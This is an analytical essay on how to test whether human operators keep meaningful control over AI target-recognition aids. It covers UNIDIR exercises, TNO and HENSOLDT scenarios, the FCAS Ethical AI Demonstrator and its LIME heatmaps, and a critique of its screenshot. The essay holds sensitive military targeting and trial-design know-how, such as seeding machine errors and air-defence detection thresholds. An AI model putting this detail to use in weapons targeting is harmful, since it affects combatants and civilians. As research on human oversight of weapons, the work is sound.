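The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held the largest published set of table-top exercises on this subject. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes the six exercises, held for different regions between September 2020 and June 2021. The 198 participants from 75 countries were technical, military and legal experts, some nominated by governments and others invited by UNIDIR.

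All four scenarios were set on land during a war between two states. They differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether there were people in it, whether its location was known, and how great the risk was to civilians and civilian buildings. For each step of the targeting cycle, from finding the target to assessing the result, the experts chose the most suitable of four levels of control: direct control by the operator, or a human in, on or out of the loop.

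For the engineers, "suitable" meant technically feasible; for the officers, it meant militarily desirable; and for the lawyers, it meant legally permissible. The experts first made their choices in the abstract, then made them again for each scenario, so they had to test their general views against particular cases. They also rated how much factors such as the environment, the type of target and the system's predictability had influenced their choices.

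The main finding was that the right type and level of control depends on the system, the orders and doctrine for its use, the operation and its surroundings, the system's advantage over other available weapons, and the applicable law. This supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's case against a single standard for all weapons. Technical experts also commonly described the AI of the time as brittle when inputs were slightly unexpected. That judgement is five years old, so testers should check the software they have.

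The exercises provide only indirect evidence about the control of decision-support systems, because UNIDIR excluded AI that helps with planning. After a pilot run, it also left out decisions made before a mission, such as approving targets and setting rules of engagement, to allow more time for discussing the mission itself. The experts gave opinions on how much control a person should have, but nobody had to exercise that control. People who say that a human must validate every attack might still validate a bad one within seconds when using an interface.

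Table-top exercises are most useful before a trial. If legal and military experts cannot agree whether a strike should go ahead, even with time to discuss it, testers have no basis for marking an operator's answer as wrong.

### Putting people into the mission

An interactive prototype lets people explore a system at their own pace. An operator simulation puts them under time pressure, gives them a workload and records what they do. TNO's search-and-rescue study falls somewhere between the two. It found that some soldiers did not want more approval requests.

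Van Diggelen and colleagues invented a country called Maresland, where a UN mission is trying to restore peace. An explosion has hit a block of flats, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One military team searches for victims, while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent a second explosion. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. The researchers added situations that might make control harder, in which a robot is out of sight, searches a house partly by itself, helps to decide which victims need treatment first, or loses its connection.

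A week after their virtual mission, the eight soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake. Over the two sessions, they raised practical problems that a document review could easily have missed. The robot's camera would be only 70 centimetres above the ground, so it might overlook a victim whom a standing person would see. An enemy who spotted a robot would know soldiers were coming. The soldiers also found it hard to be sure a robot in view was not hostile. The study did not measure how often soldiers would catch a robot's mistakes.

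Van Diggelen and colleagues also present team design patterns, which are diagrams of how people and machines share tasks and when a task passes from one to the other. They did not choose a pattern for the Maresland teams, but the patterns can help testers find the moments when control is most likely to fail. In one pattern, a drone watches an area on its own until a person notices civilians and takes over, so the scenario should bring in civilians while that person is busy. In another, before takeoff, a person orders the drone not to fly low over civilians. The scenario should include a case that the person did not foresee, such as people hidden under a tarpaulin.

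Field exercises use real equipment, which may fail in ways no programmer thought to simulate. In one exercise, Autonomous Warrior 2018, a single operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. Such a vehicle usually needs about four people, so Gaetjens and colleagues suggest that one operator could replace 68 or more. The partner countries also got 22 components to work together, and the reviewers later used the exercise's record of operators' difficulties. But an operator can keep 17 vehicles moving without understanding what is happening around each of them, so to test control, the organisers would also have to count what the operator missed.

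### Writing trouble into the scenario

A test produces weak evidence if nothing difficult happens in it, even if the simulator is expensive. At a workshop held by C2COE, NATO's centre of excellence for command and control, a research group recommended training people and machines in realistic scenarios rather than perfect laboratory conditions. They should be tested in realistic scenarios too.

*Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (Van Diggelen, 2019) describes a naval scenario from TNO in which a warship's crew notices small boats moving towards the ship. The display labels some contacts as probable fishing boats and another as a probable fast attack craft, while what is probably a drone flies nearby. The crew has little time and too much information, and faces an opponent who may be trying to manipulate it.

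Each "probable" contact leaves something for the operator to find out. For every contact, the testers should write down what it really is, what evidence would reveal this, and where the operator can find it. Without such evidence, the operator can identify the contact correctly only by luck. Such a contact can still be useful if the orders require the crew to hold fire when in doubt, because holding fire is then the right answer.

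Scenarios should have civilians appear after the software has labelled a target, so that relying on a label that was correct at first becomes dangerous. They should also include machine errors that lead to too little force, because testers would otherwise miss some cases of misplaced trust. In one of the Australian scenarios, a ground robot finds toys and children's books in a building, and the system classifies the occupants as probably children. Soldiers outside think the occupants are enemy fighters but are not sure. The commander trusts the system and uses tear gas to clear the building. The occupants turn out to be fighters, and they cause casualties among the soldiers.

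Time pressure should come from the mission. The speed of the approaching boats sets a natural deadline, whereas critics could object that nobody would face an arbitrary countdown at sea. The operator also needs other work to do. Another Australian scenario compares two people in the same training exercise. One is tired and busy, so the software takes over assigning vehicles and shortens its notifications. It makes a series of slightly poor choices, which the operator notices too late to correct. The other operator is alert, keeps control of the assignments and does much better. Testers who tried this system only with rested people and a light workload would never see the automatic takeover.

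Scenario writers can model wrong machine outputs on real incidents. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* summarises two that a speaker presented at a 2018 UN meeting on autonomous weapons. In one, an operator wrongly classed an approaching aircraft as hostile and attacked it, killing the pilot. In the other, the crew of a Predator drone mistook a vehicle full of civilians for part of an ambush. The speaker blamed people for misreading and acting on data that machines had gathered.

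When testers seed an error, the interface should present it with the same confidence as a correct output and no special warning. The error should come after a run of correct recommendations, because an obvious mistake in the first minute would put operators on guard. Testers should also leave at least one real danger unmarked, so that the scenario tests for omission errors, in which the operator misses something because the software did not flag it, as well as commission errors, in which the operator acts on a wrong recommendation.

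To include a lost link in a scenario, testers need to know exactly what the machine does when it loses contact and what the operator's screen shows. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of a drone that starts a countdown when it loses contact. If contact does not return, the drone flies to an agreed area, circles there for a set time, and then heads home or makes a controlled landing. If the operator's screen keeps showing the last picture without a clear sign that it is old, the operator may approve a strike without knowing that the scene has changed.

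Testers should also keep the simulation running after a failure, to see whether people can take over. In a third Australian scenario, a cyberattack disables the software while one operator is managing 30 vehicles, a job that would normally take about 120 people. The operator learned to do the work by hand but has not practised for months.

A change of orders can show whether people and software are still following the same rules. In the Australian reviewers' scenario, the system automatically assigns a drone from Dragonia to the forces of its ally Aldova, who then chase their enemies across a border. Dragonia's rules of engagement do not allow its drone to operate there, but nobody checked them when the drone was reassigned. The operator must break the rules or leave the troops without cover.

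Testers could run a similar test on the chat assistant designed by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB. Their paper suggests that the assistant could look up the relevant rules in a database, and warns that outdated information could lead to inappropriate suggestions. The testers would tighten the rules halfway through the mission, leave the old version in the database, and see whether the operator noticed that the assistant's advice was now wrong.

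Finally, the scenario must include a moment when it is right to refuse the strike, and refusing should be uncomfortable. For example, the target may be about to escape, or a superior may be waiting for the strike. Before the trial, the testers should agree with legal and military advisers on the correct decision and on the facts that make it correct.

Some situations have no agreed answer, which makes them unsuitable for a trial that counts right and wrong answers. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters shoot at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building that may have families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and risk their own lives, or withdraw. Experienced officers could reasonably disagree about which to choose, so this case belongs in a table-top exercise.

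A scenario can also be too hard, as when even experts cannot identify the blur. Testers learn little about the operators who fail it, but they may learn something about the interface if the real system would hide the same information.

### One boat, an easy version and a hard version

The submarine mission from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB shows how much a test depends on its scenario. The submarine detects three vessels through its camera mast. The software labels two as civilian but cannot classify the third. It draws a red box around that vessel and displays a warning that a wrong choice could harm either the submarine or civilians. The officer clicks "analyse" and sees heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the image that influenced each label. The front of the vessel made it look military. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, concludes that this is a fishing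 boat, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

This scenario is a reasonable illustration of a design, but as a test of human control it would be almost impossible to fail. The interface shows the officer which vessel to worry about and why, and a closer look removes any doubt. Diving would probably also be sensible if the vessel were a warship, so an officer who had misidentified it could still do the right thing.

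When the designers ran image recognition software on a picture of a whaling ship, the top label was "training ship", which they treat as rather civilian, at 28 per cent. "Patrol boat" came second at 20 per cent. An officer who ignored the heatmaps and accepted the top label would therefore still have correctly treated the vessel as civilian.

The designers acknowledge that the software could settle on the military label if its score were only slightly higher. The following hard version, which is invented, starts from that possibility. The boat, the harpoon and the interface stay the same:

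1. For twenty minutes, the officer classifies other vessels with the software's help, and every label is correct.
2. Headquarters reports that an enemy patrol boat is hunting a friendly supply ship nearby. New orders permit the submarine to attack it once the officer has identified it.
3. Radio contact fails, so the officer cannot ask for advice.
4. The whaling boat appears, heading towards the supply ship. The software labels it "patrol boat, 84 per cent", shows no warning and recommends an attack within two minutes.
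5. Thirty seconds later, a second vessel appears that also needs a label.

The right decision is to refuse the attack. The heatmap and the zoom are still available, but nothing prompts the officer to use them. In an earlier trial without time pressure, the slowest officer needed forty seconds to check a vessel properly, so the task is possible.

The testers also need a twin version in which the boat really is the patrol boat, with a gun where the harpoon was. There the attack is lawful and necessary under the orders, and refusing it counts as an error. Before inviting any officers, the testers can run all the versions against a few simple strategies:

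| Strategy | Published version | Hard version, whaling boat | Hard version, patrol boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the software's highest-scoring label | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Never attack, always dive | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Examine the boat, then decide | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The published version does not distinguish between these strategies, since someone who ignores the boat passes as easily as someone who studies it. In the hard version, only the officer who examines the boat passes both runs. Testers can apply the same check to any scenario, and should rewrite it if someone could pass by always agreeing or always refusing.

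Suppose twelve officers try each version. All twelve pass the published version, but only four pass both runs of the hard one. The testers can then restore one aid at a time. If eleven officers pass with the warning restored, while restoring the radio makes little difference, control over this decision depends on the warning. The testers would next need to find out how often the real software is wrong with high confidence, because the warning will not appear in those cases.

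## Building a working test: the FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator

The Ethical AI Demonstrator is an interactive prototype of a drone operator's screen. Three organisations in Germany developed it for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). France, Germany and Spain planned FCAS as a new fighter jet that would fly with drones, called remote carriers, and share data with them through a "combat cloud". FCAS was supposed to operate alongside the Eurofighter from 2040 and eventually replace it.

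Airbus Defence and Space, the lead German contractor for FCAS, commissioned the demonstrator and supplied the target recognition software. It hired Fraunhofer FKIE, a research institute for communication, information processing and ergonomics, and Data Machine Intelligence Solutions, a Munich company. A working group on responsible technology in FCAS discussed their progress. Fraunhofer's *Future Combat Air System* calls the group an independent ethics committee and lists ministries, the armed forces, universities and political foundations among its participants. However, FKIE and Airbus founded the group, so two of the three developers also hosted the discussion of their own product.

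Koch and Grohs report in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* that the working group decided in April 2021 to build the demonstrator, discussed the scenario that October, and saw version 1.0 in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023.

The developers gave several reasons for building the demonstrator. Fraunhofer FKIE's press release *Explainable AI* (2021) says the project should lay the foundations for the future certification and ethical approval of FCAS. In it, Bert van Heukelom of Data Machine Intelligence Solutions says that AI recommendations must be displayed properly to be "well understood and accepted". *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a more modest aim, to help people discuss the ethics of military AI. A realistic example is enough to start that discussion but not to support certification, which needs results. Acceptance is also a doubtful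 goal for a test of control, because operators who accept every recommendation are not checking any of them.

### Looking for missile trucks around Affoltern

The mission takes place around Affoltern am Albis, a real Swiss town that enemy forces hold in the scenario. An air force wants to destroy a power relay station there. Several SA-22 batteries protect the station. The SA-22 is a Russian air defence system that carries twelve missiles and two double-barrelled guns on a truck.

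An uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the main force and circles the area with a camera to find these trucks. According to FCAS Forum's slides, *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (October 2021), the operator's task is to assess as many of the software's detections as possible before the enemy notices the aircraft and shoots it down. An SA-22 needs only four to six seconds to launch a missile after acquiring a target.

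Two batteries guard the station from the start, and two vehicles from one of them change position during the mission. A third battery drives in from the north and a fourth from the south. Two military convoys also pass through the area. The designers meant one to distract the operator from the northern battery, and timed the other to pass on the motorway as the southern battery arrives.

The trucks are also hard to recognise. Their crews may cover the weapons with tarpaulins or paint them in different camouflage patterns, and many civilian and friendly military trucks look similar. Some countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, mount the SA-22 on German-made trucks, so an operator may correctly identify the type of vehicle and still not know whose it is.

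This scenario has a natural deadline, distractions and plausible lookalikes, so it could test operators well. Its weak point is the instruction to assess as many detections as possible, because an operator who confirms forty vehicles without looking would beat one who checks fifteen carefully. To test control, the developers would have to score correct decisions and penalise wrong ones.

Airbus has tried a similar mission with real aircraft. Aviation Today's *Airbus leads large scale manned unmanned teaming flight demo* (2022) describes a flight demonstration in which two drones located air defences with electronic sensors and three others confirmed the positions with cameras. A helicopter crew worked with one of the camera drones.

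### Koch's plan for the test

Wolfgang Koch, FKIE's chief scientist, published the most ambitious version of the design. Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, starts with two kinds of machine. "Cognitive" machines combine sensor data into a picture of the situation, and "volitive" machines turn a person's decision into chains of commands. A person who relies on them can go wrong by believing a false picture or by making a bad choice. Koch therefore wants the software to offer two kinds of help:

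- Reflective assistance helps people check whether the picture matches reality. Sensors may fail, an enemy may feed them false data, and algorithms may show objects that do not exist or miss objects that do.
- Normative assistance helps people check whether a choice complies with the norms that apply. For simplicity, Koch limits these to the rules of engagement.

In Koch's plan, operators search for enemy vehicles in several scenarios, with and without AI. With AI, the software highlights objects and labels them with the vehicle type and a level of certainty. The operator must identify all relevant objects, including any the software missed. Koch also wants to examine how people designate targets by hand, because leaving this to the AI alone "could be seen critical, even unethical".

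Before confirming a target, the operator can open a dialogue with three kinds of information.

A magnified image shows the object and highlights the parts that the software recognised. If the software reports a radar and a gun, the operator can look for them.

The dialogue also shows what each sensor contributed and which one "tipped the scales" towards classifying the object as hostile. Suppose the camera gives only weak support and the classification depends mainly on a radar signal. A single combined score would hide this, but an operator who sees each sensor's contribution can ask whether the signal came from the truck or from something in the next field.

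Finally, the software checks the object against the rules of engagement as far as fixed rules allow, and the operator confirms compliance. Here Koch draws on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer. A program can enforce a no-fly zone, or refuse to attack automatically if the probability that a target is a combatant falls below a set limit. But it cannot apply the principle of proportionality, which requires someone to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Koch also objects that numerical limits might imply that attacking two civilians in a hundred attacks is acceptable.

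Even a simple rule can give a wrong answer if its data is out of date. A green tick could then make the operator less careful, so a test of normative assistance should include cases where the check is wrong.

The dialogue is optional, which makes sense when time is short. It also means an operator can confirm a target without seeing any of this information.

Koch thinks it may be justifiable, even necessary, in some situations to use fully automated weapons on uncrewed platforms without a person approving every action, provided that a particular "somebody" is always responsible. A good result for the demonstrator's operator would therefore be little evidence about an FCAS mission in which nobody does that operator's job.

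### What the developers had built by 2023

Osswald and colleagues, from all three organisations, describe a web application with a video in the middle. In their screenshot, the software has marked four objects as air defence systems. Three buttons below the video let the operator confirm a detection, reject it or flag it for further investigation. The detected vehicle type is selected in a list on the left, and a heatmap for the detection appears on the right.

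The video is synthetic 4K footage from Airbus's pilot training environment. The developers scripted the flight of a simulated aircraft carrying a camera pod and arranged the vehicles on the ground by hand. Position data in the recording lets the software place each object on a map.

Airbus's recognition model, CeMoreDeep, works in two stages. First, a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from examples, turns the image into a set of features. Then a support vector machine, which learns boundaries between categories, uses these features to detect and classify objects. Another Airbus program stabilises the tracks and calculates latitude and longitude.

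Airbus provided the model as a black box, so the developers chose LIME, an explanation method that works without access to the model's internal calculations.

### How LIME makes a heatmap

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published the method in 2016. It finds out which parts of an image matter by hiding them and watching the score change:

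1. It divides the image into patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. It makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches hidden.
3. It runs every copy through the recognition model and records the score for the label in question.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the visible patches. Copies that are more like the original count for more.
5. It colours each patch according to its weight in the formula.

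In this invented example, the picture of a truck has only three patches: the radar, the cab and the field behind.

| What the model sees | Score for "SA-22" |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 83 |
| Cab hidden | 75 |
| Field hidden | 78 |
| Radar hidden | 43 |
| Radar and cab hidden | 35 |

The formula that fits these results is:

score = 30 + 40 × radar + 8 × cab + 5 × field

Each patch counts as 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. The radar has by far the largest weight, so it is brightest on the heatmap. A real image has many more patches, and the formula only approximates the model's scores. LIME sets the weights to minimise the sum of π × (model's score − formula's score)² over all the copies, where π is larger for copies closer to the original.

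The heatmap can show when a model relies on the wrong features. If the field had the largest weight, the model might have learned to associate missile trucks with fields, and it could give a tractor in a field the same label. The FCAS Forum raised this problem in its April 2021 slides, asking whether the most significant features cause the result or only correlate with it.

A sensible heatmap does not show that the label is correct. If a farm lorry carries pipes that look like missile tubes, the pipes will glow, and an operator may take this as confirmation. The map shows only where in the image the model found its evidence. LIME also explains only one image at a time, and because it hides patches at random, two runs on the same image can give somewhat different maps.

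Osswald and colleagues write that LIME allows users to evaluate the quality of the model's classifications. This is plausible for a mistake like the tractor but doubtful for one like the lorry. They could test the claim by showing operators both kinds of mistake, with and without the heatmap.

### The 2021 and 2023 versions compared

The first mock-up, from April 2021, offered the operator two actions, "Engage" and "Ignore". By October, the buttons were "Confirm", "Reject" and "Investigate". The operator now decided whether the software had identified an object correctly, rather than whether to attack it, and could choose to investigate if unsure. But the change left open what happens after the operator presses "Confirm". If a missile follows without another decision, "Confirm" has the same effect as "Engage".

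| | Mock-up, October 2021 | Build, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Drawings on slides | Working web application |
| Images | Plan for synthetic video | Synthetic 4K video |
| Explanation | The names of vehicle parts, "radar" and "cannon" | LIME heatmap |
| Other information for the decision | Fields for signals intelligence and the rules of engagement | Osswald and colleagues mention none |
| Choices | Confirm, reject, investigate | Confirm, reject, investigate |
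| Time limit | Until the enemy shoots down the aircraft | Osswald and colleagues mention none |
| Record of the user | The slides mention none | The interface collects the user's reactions |

The 2023 version is a working program with a real recognition model, so people can use it and not just look at it. It is narrower than the earlier plans. Osswald and colleagues do not describe runs without AI, the contribution of each sensor or a check against the rules of engagement. Operators judge only what the software has detected, so the task as described would not show whether they notice a truck the software missed. Because the video is a recording, pressing "Investigate" cannot send the aircraft back for a closer look.

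The heatmap is worse than the mock-up in one respect. An operator can check the word "cannon" against the picture, but has to interpret a bright patch first.

### What the working group asked

At its meeting on 1 October 2021, the group questioned what the demonstrator was supposed to prove. According to minutes from the FCAS Forum (2021), participants thought an operator could best judge whether it was useful. They wanted to know whether the tool would improve the operator's work and lower the error rate, and whether it would create new errors.

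Comparing Koch's runs with and without AI could answer these questions, provided that testers count each type of error separately. Suppose operators without AI find four of twelve missile trucks and never confirm a civilian lorry as a target. With AI, they find ten trucks but also confirm three lorries. Total errors fall from eight to five, but the three new ones could kill civilians.

The minutes also report that the German Air Force considers it "hopeless" to recognise the target in this scenario without AI. That is a good argument for the software but a difficulty for human control, because it is unclear how people who cannot recognise the target themselves can tell when the software is wrong. Perhaps they cannot search the whole area in time but can judge a vehicle once the software points to it. Testers could check this by giving operators single images and plenty of time. If the operators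 still cannot tell an SA-22 from a lorry, their confirmation adds nothing to the software's output.

Participants also asked what the ethical challenge in the scenario was. Earlier in the meeting, the presenters had said that the AI only helped with classification and that discrimination, the legal duty to distinguish military from civilian targets, was more difficult. The group made this a task for later. Members also disagreed about how operators would understand the percentages on the screen.

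The choice of mission makes the question about ethics harder to answer. A missile truck is a fairly clear military target, so the operator's main risk is mistaking something else for one. But the mission's purpose is to destroy a power relay station, which may supply homes and hospitals as well as an army. Someone has to decide whether the military advantage justifies the harm to civilians, and the demonstrator's operator has no part in that decision.

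The group asked for more precision about the military capability being demonstrated, the reasons for using AI, and how well people could do the job without it. Eighteen months later, FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) records participants still asking the basic questions of what humans should take over in FCAS and where human control is needed.

### No published results from operators

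Osswald and colleagues report no results from operators. They do not say which reactions the interface collects, how many people have used it or how often those people caught a mistake. Nobody else appears to have published results from operators. Koch and Grohs's 2023 presentation mentions a proposed extension and a prototyping lab where the German Air Force could give feedback, but it contains no findings. A critique of one of the demonstrator's screens has since been published.

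The demonstrator shows that developers can connect a real recognition model, an explanation method and a set of human choices in one usable interface, but not that people control the outcome when they use it. Osswald and colleagues claim that the explanation helps keep the operator "with meaningful control in the loop", but so far this is a design aim.

In the 2024 interview *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act* (Ethics and Armed Forces), Koch said the demonstrator gives soldiers an idea of what AI can do in a particular situation, what it can barely do and what it cannot do. He also described it as a way for the air force, researchers and industry to work out requirements. It can serve both purposes without any statistics, but soldiers will only learn the software's limits if they see it fail.

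Ansgar Rieks, a retired air force general, described a separate trial in the same interview. The German Air Force had tested AI for planning operations, and the operators said they would always have made the same choice as the software. This made Rieks uneasy, because he thinks an AI adviser should sometimes suggest something unexpected. Such agreement is also weak evidence of human control, because it could mean that the software was excellent, that the cases were easy, or that the operators adopted its suggestion and then believed it had been their own.

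The existing demonstrator would be a good basis for a proper operator simulation. The developers scripted the ground scene, so they know what every vehicle is and can mark each answer as right or wrong. They could also seed errors by changing the labels that the application loads with the video, but each heatmap would still belong to the original label, and an attentive operator might notice. A better method would be to add lorries to the scene until the recognition model misclassifies one as an SA-22, so that the wrong label and its heatmap both come from the model.

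The testers would still need to show that the results apply to real images. A model may recognise computer-generated trucks more easily than real, muddy ones in bad light, or it may struggle with the computer-generated ones because it was trained on photographs. FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) also warns that clever camouflage can deceive the software.

### After the end of the joint fighter

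Germany and France agreed in June 2026 to stop developing the FCAS fighter jet together. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault had argued for years about management, intellectual property and the division of work, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*, which relays a report by AeroTime. France also needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier, while Germany did not.

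Some reports, including *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026), treat FCAS as finished, but its combat cloud may survive. A German official told Shephard Media that the cloud would continue as a "European system of systems" (*FCAS future fighter jet collapse*), and President Emmanuel Macron confirmed in July that cooperation on it would continue.

Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision on another fighter by the end of March 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation*. Germany could join the programme run by Britain, Italy and Japan, or Airbus could develop a jet with other European partners for the early 2040s.

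The demonstrator depends less on this choice than its name suggests. Its operator works with a drone's camera and target recognition software, which an air force could use with almost any fighter. A new programme would still change what operators see and how quickly they must decide, so it would need its own tests.

Fraunhofer now presents its work in this field under the name FACT. *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)* says the project builds on earlier research into future air combat systems but does not name FCAS or the demonstrator. Fraunhofer promises "ethical and legal compliance by design", effective human control at all times and a traceable evaluation of automated functions. These aims closely resemble Koch's, but the description does not mention a trial with operators or say what result would count as a failure.

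## What a screenshot can and cannot show about control

Few people outside a weapons programme operate its software, so critics usually have to judge it from published pictures. Hälterlein and Weber's 2024 critique of the FCAS demonstrator, *“Meaningful Human Control” and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, relies on a single screenshot. It argues that the operator of this screen would not have meaningful human control.

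The screenshot shows two vehicles from the air. The software has labelled both as probable targets, one at 83 per cent and the other at 79. The first is labelled "SA22", the Russian missile truck in the demonstrator's scenario. A smaller window enlarges this vehicle, with red squares around two parts marked "cannon" and "radar". Green ticks appear beside "RoE", for rules of engagement, and "SIGINT", for signals intelligence, meaning intelligence from intercepted radio and radar signals. The operator can click buttons such as "Review" and "Investigate".

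### What a still image can settle

A screenshot shows which information, labels and options were on the screen at one moment. This is enough for some useful criticism. If the screenshot shows no way to reject a target, for example, a critic can identify the problem without a trial, but should still check whether the option is on another page.

A screenshot cannot show how long operators take, which details they open, how many errors they catch, what training they have had, or whether a strike stops when they refuse it. It also leaves out psychological stress, which Koch wanted the demonstrator to reproduce as realistically as possible.

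Puscas lists three properties that people need to control an autonomous system: observability (they can monitor its status), predictability (they understand how it behaves), and directability (they can influence it). A screenshot provides some evidence of observability but very little of predictability or directability. An operator who can read a label may have no idea what the software will label next, and a "Reject" button may do nothing.

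In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter jet. Puscas partly blames a badly designed display, which gave the controllers the impression that the airliner was descending towards them. A still image of that display would not have revealed the mistake, because the controllers made it while reading changing information under pressure.

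A simple screen can also be misleading. According to Puscas, many cognitive engineering specialists believe that a simple display only hides a system's complexity from its users. The FCAS screenshot is easy to read partly because it shows so little.

### Checking takes time

Operators can open background information about each object, but Hälterlein and Weber argue that if they do this for most objects, they lose much of the speed that the AI was supposed to provide. If they don't, they have to trust the software, and Hälterlein and Weber see no reason to think that FCAS would make fewer errors than similar systems.

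The screenshot shows that extra information is available. Whether the operator has time to examine it depends on the number of detections, the time each check takes and the deadline, none of which appear in the screenshot. In this invented example, the software marks 40 objects and the operator has five minutes. A full check takes 25 seconds: ten for the enlarged image, eight for the sensor data and seven for the rules of engagement.

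300 seconds ÷ 25 seconds = 12 full checks

The operator therefore cannot fully check the other 28 detections, which are 70 per cent of the total. Checking all 40 would take 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

Control then depends on what happens to those 28. If the orders forbid attacks on unchecked objects, a person still decides on every attack, but the air force may have to leave real missile trucks alone. If the operator may confirm an object without opening anything, he or she can confirm all 40 in less than three minutes, at four seconds each, and the records would show 40 human confirmations and no full checks.

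This example supports Hälterlein and Weber's concern, but the software can still save time when a person checks every detection. Suppose it marked the 40 objects in an area with 200 vehicles. One person would need about 83 minutes to check all 200 for 25 seconds each, so checking only the 40 detections saves four-fifths of the time, assuming nobody looks at the 160 unmarked vehicles. Four operators could also share the 40 checks and finish within five minutes, if the air force is willing to assign them.

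Pilots would have much less time. In April 2021 the working group on responsible technology in FCAS discussed an early sketch of the demonstrator. According to the FCAS Forum, participants considered 30 seconds for a decision in an aeroplane very unrealistic and said that 3 to 5 seconds was usual. That is too short for even one 25-second check. Participants also thought a pilot was unlikely to have five minutes of undivided attention for events on the ground.

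The reply at the same meeting was that the system's design should give people more time. The system could supply processed information earlier, and flying would no longer be the operator's main task. The demonstrator's user also plays a drone's sensor operator, who may have more time than a pilot. Only a timed mission can show whether the operator would have enough time.

### What the radar and the gun explain

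The red squares are supposed to help the operator understand the label. Hälterlein and Weber ask how the operator could know why the software identifies these details as a radar and a gun, or why it attributes them to an SA-22 rather than another military vehicle. A proper explanation would have to cover the data and how the software processes it. Most soldiers are not computer scientists, and even experts cannot follow in detail how a neural network reaches its output. Hälterlein and Weber therefore doubt that publishing the code and training data would solve the problem.

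The screenshot marks the vehicle's radar and cannons and labels it an SA-22. Those two parts are not enough to identify an SA-22, because the Gepard, a German anti-aircraft tank, also has both. The two parts would help to rule out a heavy construction vehicle, one of the lookalikes that worried the working group. A better display would mark the features that distinguish an SA-22 from the vehicles it most resembles.

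The developers presented this mock-up in October 2021. According to minutes from the FCAS Forum, someone in the working group asked why the software had identified the vehicle as an SA-22 and whether the developers would include the reasons. The reply was that the screen was a mock-up of what to expect and that users would then see some explanatory data.

However, Hälterlein and Weber set a very high standard by asking for an explanation of the software's internal processing. An officer whose colleague reports a radar on a truck does not know how the colleague's brain recognised it. The officer needs to be able to look at the truck and to know from experience what the colleague tends to get wrong. According to a similar comment in the October minutes, users have no interest in how the engine works but must be able to predict what it will do.

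Koch and Grohs concede on their 2023 slides that AI is too complex to understand fully, and they present explainable AI as a way to make its results plausible. The two sides therefore largely agree that operators will not fully understand the software, but they disagree about whether plausible results are enough for control. Only a trial with operators could settle this, because wrong labels can also look plausible, as with the farm lorry whose pipes resemble missile tubes.

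### A scene with only two vehicles

Hälterlein and Weber also object that the scene is too simple. On a busy street, the software might have to deal with dozens of civilian, friendly and enemy vehicles. They find it hard to imagine how the system could produce a trustworthy result for human targets without a deeper understanding of the situation.

The working group had raised much the same difficulty at the October 2021 meeting, where participants asked whether it was possible to see if a person was taking part in hostilities. According to the minutes, the scenario is simplified, "only shows the principle", and should become more complex step by step.

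This is a good reason not to apply conclusions from the picture to a city, but it does not show that the software or its operators would fail there. Every screenshot shows one moment that somebody chose. An earlier mock-up of the tool, in the FCAS Forum's April 2021 slides, has more than two dozen question marks across the scene, along with vehicles that the software identifies as SA-22s, marked 87 and 83 per cent. A critic who had seen only this version might have complained that the screen was too crowded.

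### Where to set the threshold

In a crowded scene, the software must choose which objects to highlight, so someone has to set a decision threshold. Hälterlein and Weber point out that a low threshold produces more false detections and a high one more missed targets, and they call the choice arbitrary.

The trade-off affects any detector whose scores for targets and other objects overlap, so no screenshot or trial is needed to prove it. In another invented example, an area contains 200 vehicles, 10 of which are missile trucks. The figures include fractions because they are averages over many missions.

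| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missile trucks detected | 90% of 10 = 9 | 70% of 10 = 7 |
| Other vehicles wrongly marked | 5% of 190 = 9.5 | 1% of 190 = 1.9 |
| Share of detections that are correct | 9 of 18.5 = 49% | 7 of 8.9 = 79% |
| Missile trucks missed | 1 | 3 |
| Time to check every detection at 25 seconds each | Nearly 8 minutes | Under 4 minutes |

More than half of the software's detections are wrong, even though it finds 90 per cent of targets and wrongly marks only 5 per cent of other vehicles, because there are 19 other vehicles for every missile truck. The share of detections that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of vehicles that are targets. If only two of the 200 vehicles were missile trucks, the same software at the lower threshold would produce 1.8 correct detections and 9.9 false ones, so about 15 per cent would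 be correct. A good result in an area with many air defences is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform in an area with few.

There can be good reasons for a particular threshold, so "arbitrary" is too strong. A missed missile truck may shoot down the aircraft that follow. A false detection takes the operator 25 seconds to check, and could get people killed if the operator does not check it.

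The best threshold also depends on how much time the operator has. Suppose every check gives the right answer. An operator with five minutes can check 12 of the 18.5 detections that pass the lower threshold. If they take them in random order, they will confirm about 5.8 missile trucks on average. With the higher threshold, they have time to check everything and will confirm all seven. With eight minutes, the lower threshold is better, by nine trucks to seven. (Sorting the detections by score would remove the lower threshold's disadvantage, because the objects that also pass the higher one would come first.)

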